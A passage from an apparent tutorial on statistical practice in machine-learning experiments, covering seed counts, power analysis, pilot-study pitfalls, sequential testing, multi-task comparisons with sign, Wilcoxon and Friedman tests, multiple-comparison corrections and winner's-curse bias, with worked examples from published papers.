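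*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) includes a power table that shows the same shortfall. The paper tests whether language models can improve the software that surrounds them, such as their prompts and tools. It compares each harness before and after revision, so the design is paired, and the changes have a standard deviation of 11.92 points. For detecting average gains of 3, 5 and 10 points, the normal formula gives 124, 45 and 12 pairs, while the exact calculation gives 126, 47 and 14. The normal formula is two pairs short in all three cases, which hardly matters at 124 but is a sizeable error at 12.

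In the CLRS-30 results, the PGN leads on Bellman-Ford by 3.1 pooled standard deviations, about the smallest gap that three runs can reliably detect. On Floyd-Warshall, it leads by 2.02 points, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.30. If those were the true values, reliably detecting the difference would take eight runs per design (derived).

### How many seeds small gains need

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to language models that learn from rewards after their initial training. The measured standard deviation between seeds was about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. The exact calculation gives 17, 45 and 100 (derived).

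Verma concludes that most small gains reported from one or three seeds are not defensible, but a caption in the book calls a 5-point gain defensible at three seeds, which contradicts the formula. With three seeds and σ = 5, a test would detect a true 5-point gain only 16% of the time. If s equaled σ, the measured gap would have to exceed 11.3 points to be significant, so a significant result would be more than double the true gain (derived).

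The conclusion about 2-point gains depends heavily on σ, which varies widely between settings. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions, and *MLToolBench* (2026) trains a 35-billion-parameter model to do machine-learning tasks with software tools. The last column of the table is derived:

| Experiment | Standard deviation between seeds, in points | Runs per method to detect a 2-point gain |
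|---|---|---|
| *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* | 0.4 | 3 |
| *MLToolBench*, baseline method | 1.0 | 6 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek reasoning | 4.4 | 77 |
| Verma | 5 | 100 |

The first three standard deviations come from only three seeds each, so the required seed counts are rough. Still, the range is wide enough to show that a σ from one project can't be assumed to hold in another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured their 7.7-point range on one configuration of one model family, and they describe applying it to other families as an assumption.

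Verma also stresses that σ must come from independent runs of the same configuration, because a spread across checkpoints or test questions gives a meaningless seed count.

Reducing σ is the other way to make a small gain detectable. In one of Verma's comparisons, training with 4-bit weights had about a third of the σ of training with 16-bit weights, which cut the planned number of seeds from 56 to about 7. That helps if you want to study 4-bit training, but it doesn't show whether the gain also exists with 16-bit weights. If the ratio between the two σ values was estimated from only a few runs, it may also be partly luck.

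### A difference that five seeds missed

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) repeated an experiment and found out how much the number of seeds matters. They train vision models on computer-generated scenes while a search algorithm looks for the scenes each model handles worst. The score is the largest error that a stronger search can then find, so lower is better.

On a task of estimating the direction a surface faces at each pixel, the method Simple-PAT had an average worst-case error of 27° over five seeds, compared with 37° for the best of four baselines. The difference was significant against only one baseline, with Mann-Whitney p-values of 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15 against the others. Four of the Simple-PAT runs had errors between 19.1° and 28.3°, but the fifth had an error of 44.3°, worse than the average of three of the baselines.

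Nugent and Deng then estimated the power of their test by simulation. For each method, they divided the five scores by their geometric mean, leaving only the relative spread. They drew new groups of scores from these values with replacement, multiplied the baseline's scores by 1.5 to create a real difference, and ran the rank test. Across 4,000 simulated experiments, the test detected the difference 33% of the time with 5 seeds, 69% with 10 and 84% with 15.

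In a replication with 15 seeds, Simple-PAT now beat all four baselines, with a largest p-value of 0.0020. The estimated advantage had hardly changed, with the best baseline's error at 1.35 times Simple-PAT's, compared with 1.40 times in the first experiment. The first experiment had therefore failed to detect a real difference.

The power estimates are rough because they reuse only five scores per method. One of the five original Simple-PAT runs had an error above 40°, compared with two of 15 in the replication, so the simulation probably included too many bad runs. Running the simulation before the first experiment would have been more useful, because it could have changed the number of seeds.

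### The danger of planning from a pilot

The usual way to get σ is to run a pilot, which is a small preliminary experiment. The Colas tutorial, *How Many Random Seeds?*, sets out the procedure in three steps:

1. Run a pilot of both methods and calculate their standard deviations.
2. Choose the number of runs that gives the required power.
3. Run that many and apply the test.

The tutorial's example compares two versions of DDPG on the simulated running robot. A pilot with five runs of each version gave mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If the true difference were as large as in the pilot, a one-sided test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs per version and 19% of the time with ten, so the tutorial uses ten. A two-sided 5% test would need 13 (derived). With ten runs, the difference was significant. The standard deviations were then 1,086 and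 1,454, so the second version, which had varied less in the pilot, now varied more.

This example takes both σ and Δ from the pilot, and both estimates are unreliable. The pilot's difference of 1,382 has a 95% interval of about −360 to 3,130 (derived). Because the required n depends on 1/Δ², overestimating the difference can make the final experiment far too small. It is safer to set Δ to the smallest gain that would matter to a user, because that value doesn't depend on the pilot.

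Errors in σ also get squared. In 95% of three-run pilots, s falls between 0.16σ and 1.92σ, so the number of runs you really need is between 0.27 and 39 times the number you planned. A plan for 10 runs could be right for anything from 3 to about 390. The error is usually in the worse direction, because three runs tend to underestimate σ. In 39% of three-run pilots, the plan contains less than half of the runs needed. Larger pilots narrow the range (all derived):

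| Runs in the pilot | Runs really needed, as a multiple of the plan (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

The Colas tutorial gives the example of a five-run pilot that underestimates σ by 40%, which happens in about one in six five-run pilots (derived). A researcher relying on this pilot would plan 7 runs instead of 17 to detect a gap of 0.9σ with a one-sided test, and would then detect the gap slightly less than half the time (derived). The tutorial recommends at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the final experiment than the calculation gives.

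Few people who can afford only three runs can afford a 20-run pilot, but there are cheaper ways to get a better σ:

- **Pool the spread over several settings.** Eight configurations with three seeds each, as in the ε-SegFormer experiments, narrow the range in the table to between 0.55 and 2.3 (derived), provided that σ is similar in all eight.
- **Use a σ that someone has already measured from many runs** of the same system on the same task.
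- **Plan for a larger σ than the pilot shows.** The true σ is below 2.1 s in 80% of three-run pilots (derived). Planning with 2.1 s takes about 4.5 times as many runs, which is what it costs to rely on so little information.

### Rare failures need more runs

All of these calculations assume roughly normal scores. Patterson and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, show how this assumption can fail. They trained the algorithm DQN on a simple navigation task where about 5% of runs end with very low scores. A set of ten runs has a 60% chance of including no failures, which makes the average look too high and the spread too small. Four of the confidence intervals they calculated from ten runs missed the true mean.

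They found that about 20 runs were enough to show the real variation in this example, and 30 to estimate the average accurately. Even these numbers depend partly on luck. If 5% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 86% with three runs and 36% with 20, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one (derived).

Statistical methods that assume less about the scores still need many runs, so running more seeds is the main remedy for skewed scores. An interval based on Bernstein's inequality, which makes few assumptions, contained the true mean, but it needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, compared with 30 for a bootstrap interval.

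### Getting more from paired runs

Pairing runs can reduce the number of seeds needed. If r is the correlation between the scores of paired runs, the formula becomes n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² (1 − r)/Δ², so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of pairs needed. As in the harness example, the formula's result is about two pairs too low.

A high correlation is hard to get, and Patterson and colleagues describe a common programming mistake that lowers it. Suppose one method adds an extra part to the neural network, and both methods start from seed 0. Setting the larger network's initial weights uses more random numbers, so every later random number differs between the two methods, including the one that sets the agent's starting position. Using separate random-number generators for the network and the environment fixes this, since both methods then start in the same place and face the same random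 events.

Even with this fix, you shouldn't plan on a high r without evidence, as the TG-IES results showed.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

If three seeds give p = 0.08, adding a few more and retesting until p drops below 0.05 inflates the false-win rate. Each new test is another chance for a false win, and stopping at the first p below 0.05 leaves no further runs to correct a lucky result.

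If a researcher compares two equally good methods after every batch of runs and stops at the first significant result, the false-win rate is 8% with up to two batches, 14% with up to five and 19% with up to ten (derived, assuming equal batch sizes and known σ). With no limit on the number of batches, the researcher will eventually get a significant result.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% between them. For example, a researcher could test after five seeds and again after ten, and require p < 0.025 each time. Nugent and Deng decided to run more seeds after seeing a non-significant result, so their 15-seed replication was a second look. Doubling its largest p-value, 0.0020, to account for this gives 0.004, so their conclusion holds.

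Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, developed a more efficient version of this idea for reinforcement learning. It builds on group sequential tests, which clinical trials use to stop early when a treatment clearly works. The researcher first chooses the number of runs per batch (N), the maximum number of batches (K) and the overall error rate, usually 5%. After each batch, AdaStop does the following:

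1. It calculates the gap between the two methods from all the runs so far.
2. It shuffles the method labels within each batch many times and recalculates the gap each time. Shuffles that would have ended the experiment at an earlier look are no longer eligible.
3. It sets the threshold so that two methods with identical score distributions would have at most a 5%/K chance of stopping at this look.
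4. If the real gap exceeds the threshold, it stops and reports a difference. Otherwise, the researcher runs the next batch, up to the maximum.

The chances of a false positive over all K looks add up to at most 5%, so the researcher can look at the data after every batch without raising the overall error rate above 5%.

With five runs per batch and at most five batches, the test after each batch can use up to 1 percentage point of the error rate. The smallest possible p-value after the first batch is 0.8%, so AdaStop stops there only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With three runs per batch, the smallest p-value is 10%, so AdaStop cannot stop after the first batch (derived).

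Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on existing scores from two algorithms, SAC and TD3, on the simulated running robot. With batches of four and a maximum of 20 runs per method, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used 12 runs on average. A t-test with a fixed number of runs needed 15 runs for 80% power. The saving depends on a real difference between the methods. In a larger comparison with a maximum of 30 runs, some decisions needed only five runs, but the comparisons that used all 30 were those where AdaStop found no difference.

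The guarantee also covers only methods with identical score distributions, and two methods can have the same mean but different distributions. In simulations of this case, AdaStop declared a difference up to about 10% of the time when one method's scores had two equal peaks, and up to 20% when a tenth of its runs scored far above the rest. Mathieu and colleagues advise setting the maximum to at least 30 runs per method. This rules out AdaStop for researchers limited to three runs, although those who can do 30 may not need them all.

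Of 18 reinforcement-learning papers at the 2022 ICML conference that used a popular set of simulated robots, 11 used three to five training runs and only three used more than ten.

### When you can afford only three runs

One option is to test the idea on a smaller version of the experiment. If each small run needs a tenth of the compute, the compute for 3 full-size runs per method is enough for 30 small ones, which can detect a gap of 0.74σ instead of 3.07σ. The small version is therefore more informative if its gap, in SD units, is at least a quarter as large as the full-size one (derived). The result strictly applies only to the small version, but the full-size runs can then check whether the gain is similar at full scale.

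Patterson and colleagues recommend starting with small environments that isolate the problem a method is meant to solve. To test an agent's memory, for example, they suggest a small grid where the agent must remember that pressing a button unlocks a reward. Such a task can exaggerate the effect and reduce the compute needed, and both make the difference easier to detect.

Another option is to compare fewer methods. Running two methods with seven seeds each takes 14 runs, one fewer than running five methods with three seeds each, and reduces the smallest detectable gap from 3.1σ to 1.6σ (derived). Patterson and colleagues similarly suggest adding one new component to an existing algorithm and comparing the two versions, rather than comparing against a long list of unrelated algorithms.

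Three seeds are enough when the effect is large. In *MLToolBench*, the new training method, SPICE, scored 20.8 points higher on average than the baseline on tasks similar to those in training. That gain is about twenty times the baseline's standard deviation of 1.0 point. On less familiar tasks the gain was 5.0 points, and every SPICE run beat every baseline run on both sets of tasks. But all the runs started from the same partly trained model, so the three seeds show only how much results vary from the final stage of training.

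If the expected gain is small and no version of the experiment takes less compute, the remaining option is to claim less. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) does this well. It tests whether keeping groups of a network's weights at right angles to each other helps beyond fixing their length. Because it argues that there is no gain, it reports the largest improvement that each 95% interval allows. In one comparison, the interval for the improvement in score from fixing the length was 1.73 to 2.50. The interval for the change from adding the right-angle rule was −0.19 to 0.01, which allows a further gain of at most 0.01.

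Three seeds usually give a wide interval. If each method has a standard deviation of 1 point, a measured gain of 0.5 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a 1.8-point loss to a 2.8-point gain (derived). These results can rule out a 5-point gain, but they can't show whether the method helps.

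## Combining results over many tasks

Three runs per method give a noisy comparison on one task, but most papers compare methods on many tasks, and averaging over the tasks removes much of the noise. On one task, the difference between two three-run means has a standard error of σ√(2/3), or 0.82σ, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. If a researcher trains each method three times on each of 30 tasks, with separate runs for each task and the same σ on all of them, the average of the 30 differences has a standard error of 0.82σ/√30 = 0.15σ. This is as precise as 90 runs of each method on a single task. The average has an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.42σ, while a single task with three runs per method has the same chance only if the lead is 3.07σ (derived).

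### What the average supports

The average supports the claim that the better method would probably lead again on average over those 30 tasks if someone repeated all the training with new seeds. It doesn't show which tasks the lead comes from. A method that is 0.4σ ahead on average could be 4σ ahead on three tasks and level on the other 27.

A claim about new tasks needs a wider interval. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes fixed factors, such as the methods under comparison, from random factors, which stand for a larger set that the researcher wants to generalise to. If tasks are a random factor and the true lead varies between them with standard deviation τ, the average over M tasks with n runs per method has a standard error of:

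√((τ² + 2σ²/n)/M)

If τ equals σ, 30 tasks with three seeds give a standard error of 0.24σ. Ten seeds per task would reduce this only to 0.20σ, while using the same 180 runs on 90 tasks with one seed each would reduce it to 0.18σ (derived). Adding tasks is therefore better than adding seeds when the goal is to generalise. The formula assumes that the tasks resemble a random sample, which is doubtful if several are variations on one problem.

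Averaging also requires scores on a common scale. Wainer gives the example of an error of $30,000 in predicting house prices and an error of 3.3 in predicting wine quality, which have no meaningful average. Percentages avoid that problem, but a single noisy task can still account for most of the variance of the average. If one task has a σ of 12 points and the other 29 have a σ of 1 point, the noisy task contributes 83% (derived). The MPNN's standard deviation on Jarvis' march was about 12 points.

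An unusual gap on one task can affect the average as much as noise does. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to answer questions with a search engine and reports the average score over seven question-answering benchmarks. Its instruction-tuned model beats an earlier method, GiGPO, by 0.9 points on average. GiGPO is far ahead on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and behind on the other six benchmarks. Without Bamboogle, IG-Search's average lead would be 4.7 points (derived).

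With three runs, dividing each gap by that task's own standard deviation is a poor way to put tasks on one scale. The pooled standard deviation falls below half its true value on 9% of tasks, which more than doubles the scaled gap on about three tasks in 30 (derived). Scaling by fixed reference points, such as the scores of a random player and a human, is safer.

### Counting wins, ties and losses

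Many papers count a method's wins, ties and losses across tasks. If two equally good methods are each run with three seeds on each of 30 tasks, the one-SD margin rule gives about 5 wins, 5 losses and 20 ties on average, because it declares a false winner on 34.5% of tasks. The no-overlap rule gives about 1 win and 1 loss. Under the one-SD margin rule, one method leads the other by seven or more wins in about 4% of such comparisons (derived). A paper using that rule can therefore usually list several tasks on which its method "wins", even if the method is no better than the baseline.

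The same arithmetic can show that a set of results is not pure noise. If the five CLRS-30 designs were equally good, about five of the 30 tasks would have an outright winner. The published table has 21, so the designs differ on some tasks. The PGN and the MPNN each have eight outright wins, but this doesn't show that they are equally good overall, because those counts ignore how the two compare on the other 14 tasks.

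A count also ignores the size of each lead, so a win by 0.26 points on breadth-first search counts for more than a 5.75-point lead on Prim's algorithm, which the rule calls a tie. It also ignores small leads that all point the same way. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, imagines an algorithm that beats another on each of 1,000 datasets, never by a significant margin. Chance could explain any one of these leads, but not all 1,000. Demšar concludes that counting only significant wins makes a comparison less reliable, although people do it to make the comparison more reliable. Demšar surveyed papers from five machine learning conferences and found that between 4% and 16% a year used such counts.

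The one-SD margin rule's bias towards the steadier method also affects the win counts. If two methods have the same true mean on every task, but one gets the same score on every run of a task, a typical count over 30 tasks with three seeds would be 15 wins to 3 for the steady method (derived). This makes the steady method look clearly better when the two are equal on average. The no-overlap rule and a plain comparison of means don't have this bias.

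A small change in procedure can also change which method wins on an individual task. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared GPTQ and AWQ, two ways of shrinking a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Drawing a different sample was enough to reverse the winner in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

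### The sign test

The sign test checks whether wins and losses are more lopsided than chance would produce. If two methods are equally good, each is equally likely to win any given task, so the number of wins follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

Suppose a method wins on 8 tasks and loses on 1. If each task were a fair coin toss, there would be 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. Nine of them contain exactly one loss and one contains none, so 10 outcomes are at least this favourable to the method. Another 10 are at least this favourable to the baseline, so the two-sided p-value is 20/512 = 0.039.

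The p-value depends on how you treat ties. Suppose the 8 wins and 1 loss came from 30 tasks, with 21 ties. If you drop the ties, the p-value is still 0.039. Demšar argues that ties support the hypothesis that the methods are equal, and recommends splitting them evenly between the two methods, ignoring one tie if the number is odd. The count then becomes 18 wins and 11 losses, and p = 0.26 (derived).

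Dropping ties is valid when equally good methods have equal chances of winning, because the test then needs only the ratio of wins to losses. Splitting them better matches the question of whether the method wins on most tasks. Most of these ties come from the overlap rule, so it is better to avoid them by comparing the two means on every task, however small the gap, and applying the sign test to all 30 results. A method must then be ahead on at least 21 tasks for p to fall below 0.05 (derived).

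It is best to calculate the p-value exactly, because several entries in Demšar's table of wins needed for significance are too lenient for a two-sided 5% test. The table counts, for instance, 7 wins out of 8 (p = 0.070) and 10 out of 13 (p = 0.092) as significant. Demšar also counts 11 wins out of 14 as significant in an example, but the exact p-value is 0.057 (derived).

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

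The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. It ranks the differences by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the tasks that each method won. If the methods are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

Demšar illustrates the Wilcoxon signed-rank test by comparing C4.5, an algorithm that builds decision trees, with a version that tunes one of its default settings. Over 14 datasets, the tuned version scored higher on ten, lower on two, and tied on two. When the differences are ranked by size, its largest gain (0.063) gets rank 14 and its largest loss (0.008) gets rank 7. With the ranks of the ties split evenly, the ranks sum to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the default. The difference is significant at the 5% level because the smaller sum is no more than 21. The normal approximation gives p = 0.011 (derived), compared with 0.057 for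 the sign test, because the signed-rank test takes into account that the losses were small.

Each task contributes one difference to the test, which does not use the standard deviation between runs. Having only three seeds makes these differences noisier, which lowers the test's power but does not produce extra false wins. The task is the unit of replication, so reaching the 5% level takes at least six tasks, as the sign-flip test takes at least six paired runs.

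Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test over the paired t-test for comparing two methods on many datasets, because a few extreme datasets can distort a t-test and normality can't be checked with small samples. In experiments on random selections of ten datasets from a pool of 40, the Wilcoxon test usually gave lower p-values than the t-test, and the sign test was much weaker than both. The experiments don't show which verdicts were correct, since nobody knows which algorithm was truly better on those datasets.

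The next table shows what each analysis loses in a simple case where one method is truly better by 0.5σ on each of 30 tasks and both methods have three seeds per task. All values in the table are derived.

| Analysis | Chance of detecting the lead |
|---|---|
| Average difference, with σ estimated from all tasks | 91% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | about 89% |
| Sign test on which mean is higher | 72% |
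| Sign test on one-SD margin wins and losses, dropping ties | 60% |

### Ranking several methods with the Friedman test

With more than two methods, researchers often rank them on each task and compare the average ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance. For k methods on N tasks with average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the statistic is:

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

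Demšar compares k = 4 versions of C4.5 on N = 14 datasets. The average ranks are 3.143 for the default, 2.000 and 2.893 for the versions that tune one setting each, and 1.964 for the version that tunes both. The Friedman statistic χ² is 9.28. Because the plain χ² test is too cautious, Demšar converts this to an F statistic, (N − 1)χ²/(N(k − 1) − χ²) = 3.69. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 2.85, so Demšar rejects the hypothesis that all four versions are equivalent.

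The Friedman test found an overall difference among the versions but does not identify which ones differ. The Nemenyi test compares every pair and requires a minimum gap in average rank, here 1.25. The largest gap is 1.18, so it finds no significant difference between any two versions.

When two methods are compared by average rank, the result depends on which other methods are in the table, which isn't true of average scores. For example, suppose method A beats B on six of ten tasks, with no other method between them, and B beats A on the other four, with the same two methods between them each time. B's average rank is better by 0.6, but without those two methods, A's is better by 0.2. A pairwise Wilcoxon test avoids this problem because it uses only the scores of the two methods being compared.

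Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, use both approaches. They test 18 methods for finding unusual rows in tables, using 47 datasets and five seeds per dataset, with a new train/test split for each seed. Their own methods, ZEN and FOCUS, use a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. ZEN leaves the network unchanged, while FOCUS trains it further on each dataset. The score is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal row. The reference data contain unlabelled anomalies in one setting and none in the other.

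| Method | AUROC, with anomalies | Average rank | AUROC, clean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 80.0 | 5.9 | 85.9 | 4.9 |
| ZEN | 79.7 | 6.0 | 85.2 | 5.6 |
| Isolation Forest | 76.4 | 7.2 | 79.6 | 8.4 |
| Nearest neighbours on raw data | 73.9 | 7.8 | 85.1 | 4.4 |

On clean data, FOCUS has the highest average score, but the nearest-neighbour method has the best average rank. The two measures can differ because datasets with large gaps have more weight in the average score, while a narrow win affects the average rank as much as a wide one.

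Bershtman and Cohen base their claims on Wilcoxon tests. With anomalies in the reference data, FOCUS leads Isolation Forest by 3.6 points (p = 0.01) and the nearest-neighbour method by 6.1 points (p = 0.02). The larger lead has the larger p-value, probably because it comes from fewer datasets. On clean data, FOCUS beats ZEN on 31 of 47 datasets (p = 0.02). A sign test on the same count gives about 0.04 (derived). Five seeds per dataset are enough because the replication comes from the 47 datasets.

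Average ranks reported without a significance test can support much less. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoMETab*, report an average rank of 2.1 ± 1.3 for their model and 2.3 ± 1.8 for TabM on 37 datasets, where the ± describes variation between datasets. The gap of 0.2 would be significant only if the two models' ranks were correlated at about 0.98 across datasets (derived). Choi and colleagues rightly call the ranks descriptive and don't claim that their model is statistically better.

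### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* addresses the same problem with intervals instead of significance tests. Its main experiment uses Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which each agent gets only two to three hours of play. Earlier papers mostly reported three or five runs per game. The study trained six algorithms 100 times on each game, 15,600 runs in total, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs to see what a paper with three, five or ten runs per game would have reported.

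Papers on this benchmark usually reported the median over games of each game's average score. That median was noisy and biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with three runs was 0.05 away from the value with 100 runs, on a scale where 1 is the gap between a random player and a human. SPR's average improvement over a rival was only 0.08. The study also compared SPR with an artificial copy whose scores it had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, it took 25 runs per game to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

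The paper recommends the **interquartile mean** instead. It pools the scores from every game and run, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and three runs, it averages the middle 39 of 78 scores. Extreme scores have little influence on it, but it uses far more of the data than a median does. For SPR, the difference between the results from three and 100 runs shrank from 0.05 to 0.006, and the interquartile mean needed far fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

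To get an interval, the paper uses a **stratified bootstrap**:

1. For each task separately, draw n runs with replacement from that task's n runs.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean, or another summary, from the resampled scores.
3. Repeat many times (the paper uses 50,000) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The intervals were good with about ten runs per task and too narrow with three. For a plain average over many tasks, resampling three scores per task underestimates the standard error by 18%, as it does for a single task, but many tasks together give a good estimate of the spread. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true average 89% of the time with three runs, 92% with five and 94% with ten (derived), compared with 75% for three runs on one task. Multiplying the width by √(n/(n − 1)), or 1.22 with three runs, corrects most of the shortfall.

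The paper's third tool is the **probability of improvement**, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. With three runs per method, each task has nine pairs of runs. You calculate the share of pairs the new method wins, counting ties as half, and average it over tasks. If a method leads by 0.5σ on every task, the probability is 64% (derived). In the paper's analysis of published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had a probability of only 50–70%, and one had 40–50%.

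Every summary leaves out some information. The probability of improvement ignores the size of the gain, and a method that makes progress only on the hardest quarter of tasks may not improve its interquartile mean. The paper found that the ranking of algorithms depended on the summary used, so researchers should choose one before seeing the results and publish the scores of every run. Its usual confidence intervals reflect the variation expected from new runs on the same games, and they became much wider when the study resampled the games too.

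### When one model produces all the scores

The standard error of 0.15σ is valid only if noise on one task is independent of noise on another. This is true for CLRS-30, where researchers train a separate network for each algorithm. It isn't true when researchers train a single model and test it on every benchmark, because an unlucky training run can lower all the scores together.

In *IG-Search*, Liang and colleagues trained their method and a baseline, AutoRefine, with three seeds each and tested every model on seven benchmarks. Their method led on all seven, by 0.9 to 4.6 points. They reported p < 0.01 from a paired t-test on the seven differences. The test treats the benchmarks as independent replications, but all seven differences come from the same three trained models per method.

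The paper also gives the standard deviation between seeds for each benchmark and for the average of the seven, which is enough to check for dependence:

| Standard deviation of the seven-benchmark average, in points | AutoRefine | IG-Search |
|---|---|---|
| If the benchmarks varied independently (derived) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Reported | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| If the benchmarks moved exactly together (derived) | 0.94 | 0.73 |

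The reported values imply an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.67 for AutoRefine and 0.37 for IG-Search (derived). Three seeds give only a rough estimate, but the benchmarks don't look independent.

Correlation makes the paired t-test understate uncertainty, because the test's uncertainty estimate depends only on the scatter between the seven differences, and noise that shifts them all together doesn't increase that scatter. If the correlation is 0.5 and two methods are equally good, a 5% test over seven benchmarks gives a significant difference in 42% of comparisons (derived).

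The remedy is to average the benchmarks within each run, which leaves one score per trained model, and then compare the runs. The averages are 43.0 ± 0.5 for IG-Search and 40.5 ± 0.8 for AutoRefine. Welch's test gives p = 0.015 and a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 4.1 points for the gain, whereas the t-test over benchmarks gives p = 0.001 (derived). The improvement is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Liang and colleagues also point out that the error bars don't overlap on any of the four benchmarks that need several searches per question, but those four results come from the same six models, so they aren't independent.

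### Correcting for many comparisons

With k independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten tests and, as Wainer notes, 99.4% for 100. Comparing five methods in pairs takes ten tests, and comparing 18 methods takes 153.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. **Holm's procedure** gives the same protection and finds more real differences:

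1. Sort the k p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its threshold. That result and all those after it are not significant.

In Demšar's C4.5 example, checking whether tuning improves on the default takes three tests. The p-values are 0.016 for tuning both settings, 0.019 for tuning the first and 0.607 for tuning the second. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so two of the three tuned versions beat the default. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.017 for all three, so only the version with both settings tuned does. The Nemenyi test, which compares all six pairs, showed no significant differences.

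Researchers should therefore decide in advance whether to compare every pair of methods or only one method with its rivals. Bershtman and Cohen compared every pair, and also applied Holm's procedure to the 16 tests of FOCUS against the baselines to check whether FOCUS beats them. For comparing every pair, *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* proposes more powerful procedures than the Nemenyi test.

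Three seeds can support a claim about the average but rarely a list of the tasks on which a method wins. A single test of the average, chosen in advance, needs no correction, but with 30 tasks, Holm's procedure requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0017. A t-test with three runs per method reaches that only if the gap is about 6.1 pooled standard deviations (derived). The PGN's lead on Bellman-Ford, with p = 0.02, would not qualify if it were one of 30 tests. An exact test on three runs per method can't give a p-value below 0.10, so it could never qualify.

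### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the true lead on each task together with the mean δ and standard deviation τ of those leads. It assumes that the true leads are normally distributed and that the measured lead on each task is the true lead plus seed noise with variance 2σ²/n.

The estimate for each task is a compromise between its measured lead and the average over all tasks. The weight on the measured lead is:

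w = τ² / (τ² + 2σ²/n)

Suppose that τ is 0.5σ, the average lead is 0.2σ, and one task shows a lead of 2σ with three seeds. Then w = 0.27, and the estimated lead on that task is 0.27 × 2σ + 0.73 × 0.2σ = 0.69σ. Judging by the other tasks, most of the 2σ was probably luck. The same model predicts that the method would be truly better on about 66% of new tasks (derived), which neither an average nor a p-value provides.

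Williams recommends Bayesian models of this kind because they give probabilities for the size of a difference rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Wainer's Bayesian model uses only win counts, so it ignores the size of each lead. It gives each algorithm an ability score that determines its chance of beating each of the others, and it can handle tables in which some algorithms have no result on some datasets.

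Hierarchical models rely on the tasks being similar enough that results on one improve the estimates for the others. With seven benchmarks, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.64 to 2.2 times its estimate, even without seed noise (derived). A normal distribution also fits badly when one task is truly different. On Bamboogle, GiGPO was 22 points ahead of a model that beat it on the six other benchmarks. A hierarchical model would pull that gap towards the others, which is right if the gap was luck and wrong if GiGPO really is better at that kind of question. More seeds on Bamboogle would help to show which is true.

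## Wins picked from many attempts

The error rates in earlier sections apply to a comparison that someone chose before seeing any scores. Researchers often try many versions of a method and report the best one, which makes a lucky win much more likely.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants that are no better than the baseline, and compares three runs of each with three fresh baseline runs. Each comparison produces a false win for the variant 4.2% of the time under the no-overlap rule and 17.3% under the one-SD margin rule, half the two-sided rates given earlier. The chance of at least one false win in 20 is then 1 − (1 − 0.042)²⁰ = 57% under the first rule and 98% under the second (derived).

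Most researchers compare every variant with the same three baseline runs. This lowers the two chances of at least one false win to 30% and 74%, but the average number of false wins stays at 0.8 and 3.5. The false wins cluster because unlucky baseline runs make many variants look good at once. Under the no-overlap rule, an experiment with any false wins has 2.8 of them on average if the baseline is shared and 1.5 if it isn't (all derived). So when several variants beat the same baseline runs, their wins aren't independent evidence that the variants are better.

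### Why the winner's gain is too large

The variant with the best score is usually one that was both good and lucky, and the luck won't repeat. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, use a standard formula for the size of this effect. If J equally good variants have normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation s, the highest score is on average:

μ + s · c_J

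Here c_J is the average maximum of J draws from a standard normal distribution. For a mean of n runs, s is σ/√n. The table shows how far the best of J variants appears to beat an equally good baseline, in units of σ (all derived):

| Variants tried | One run each | Three runs each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
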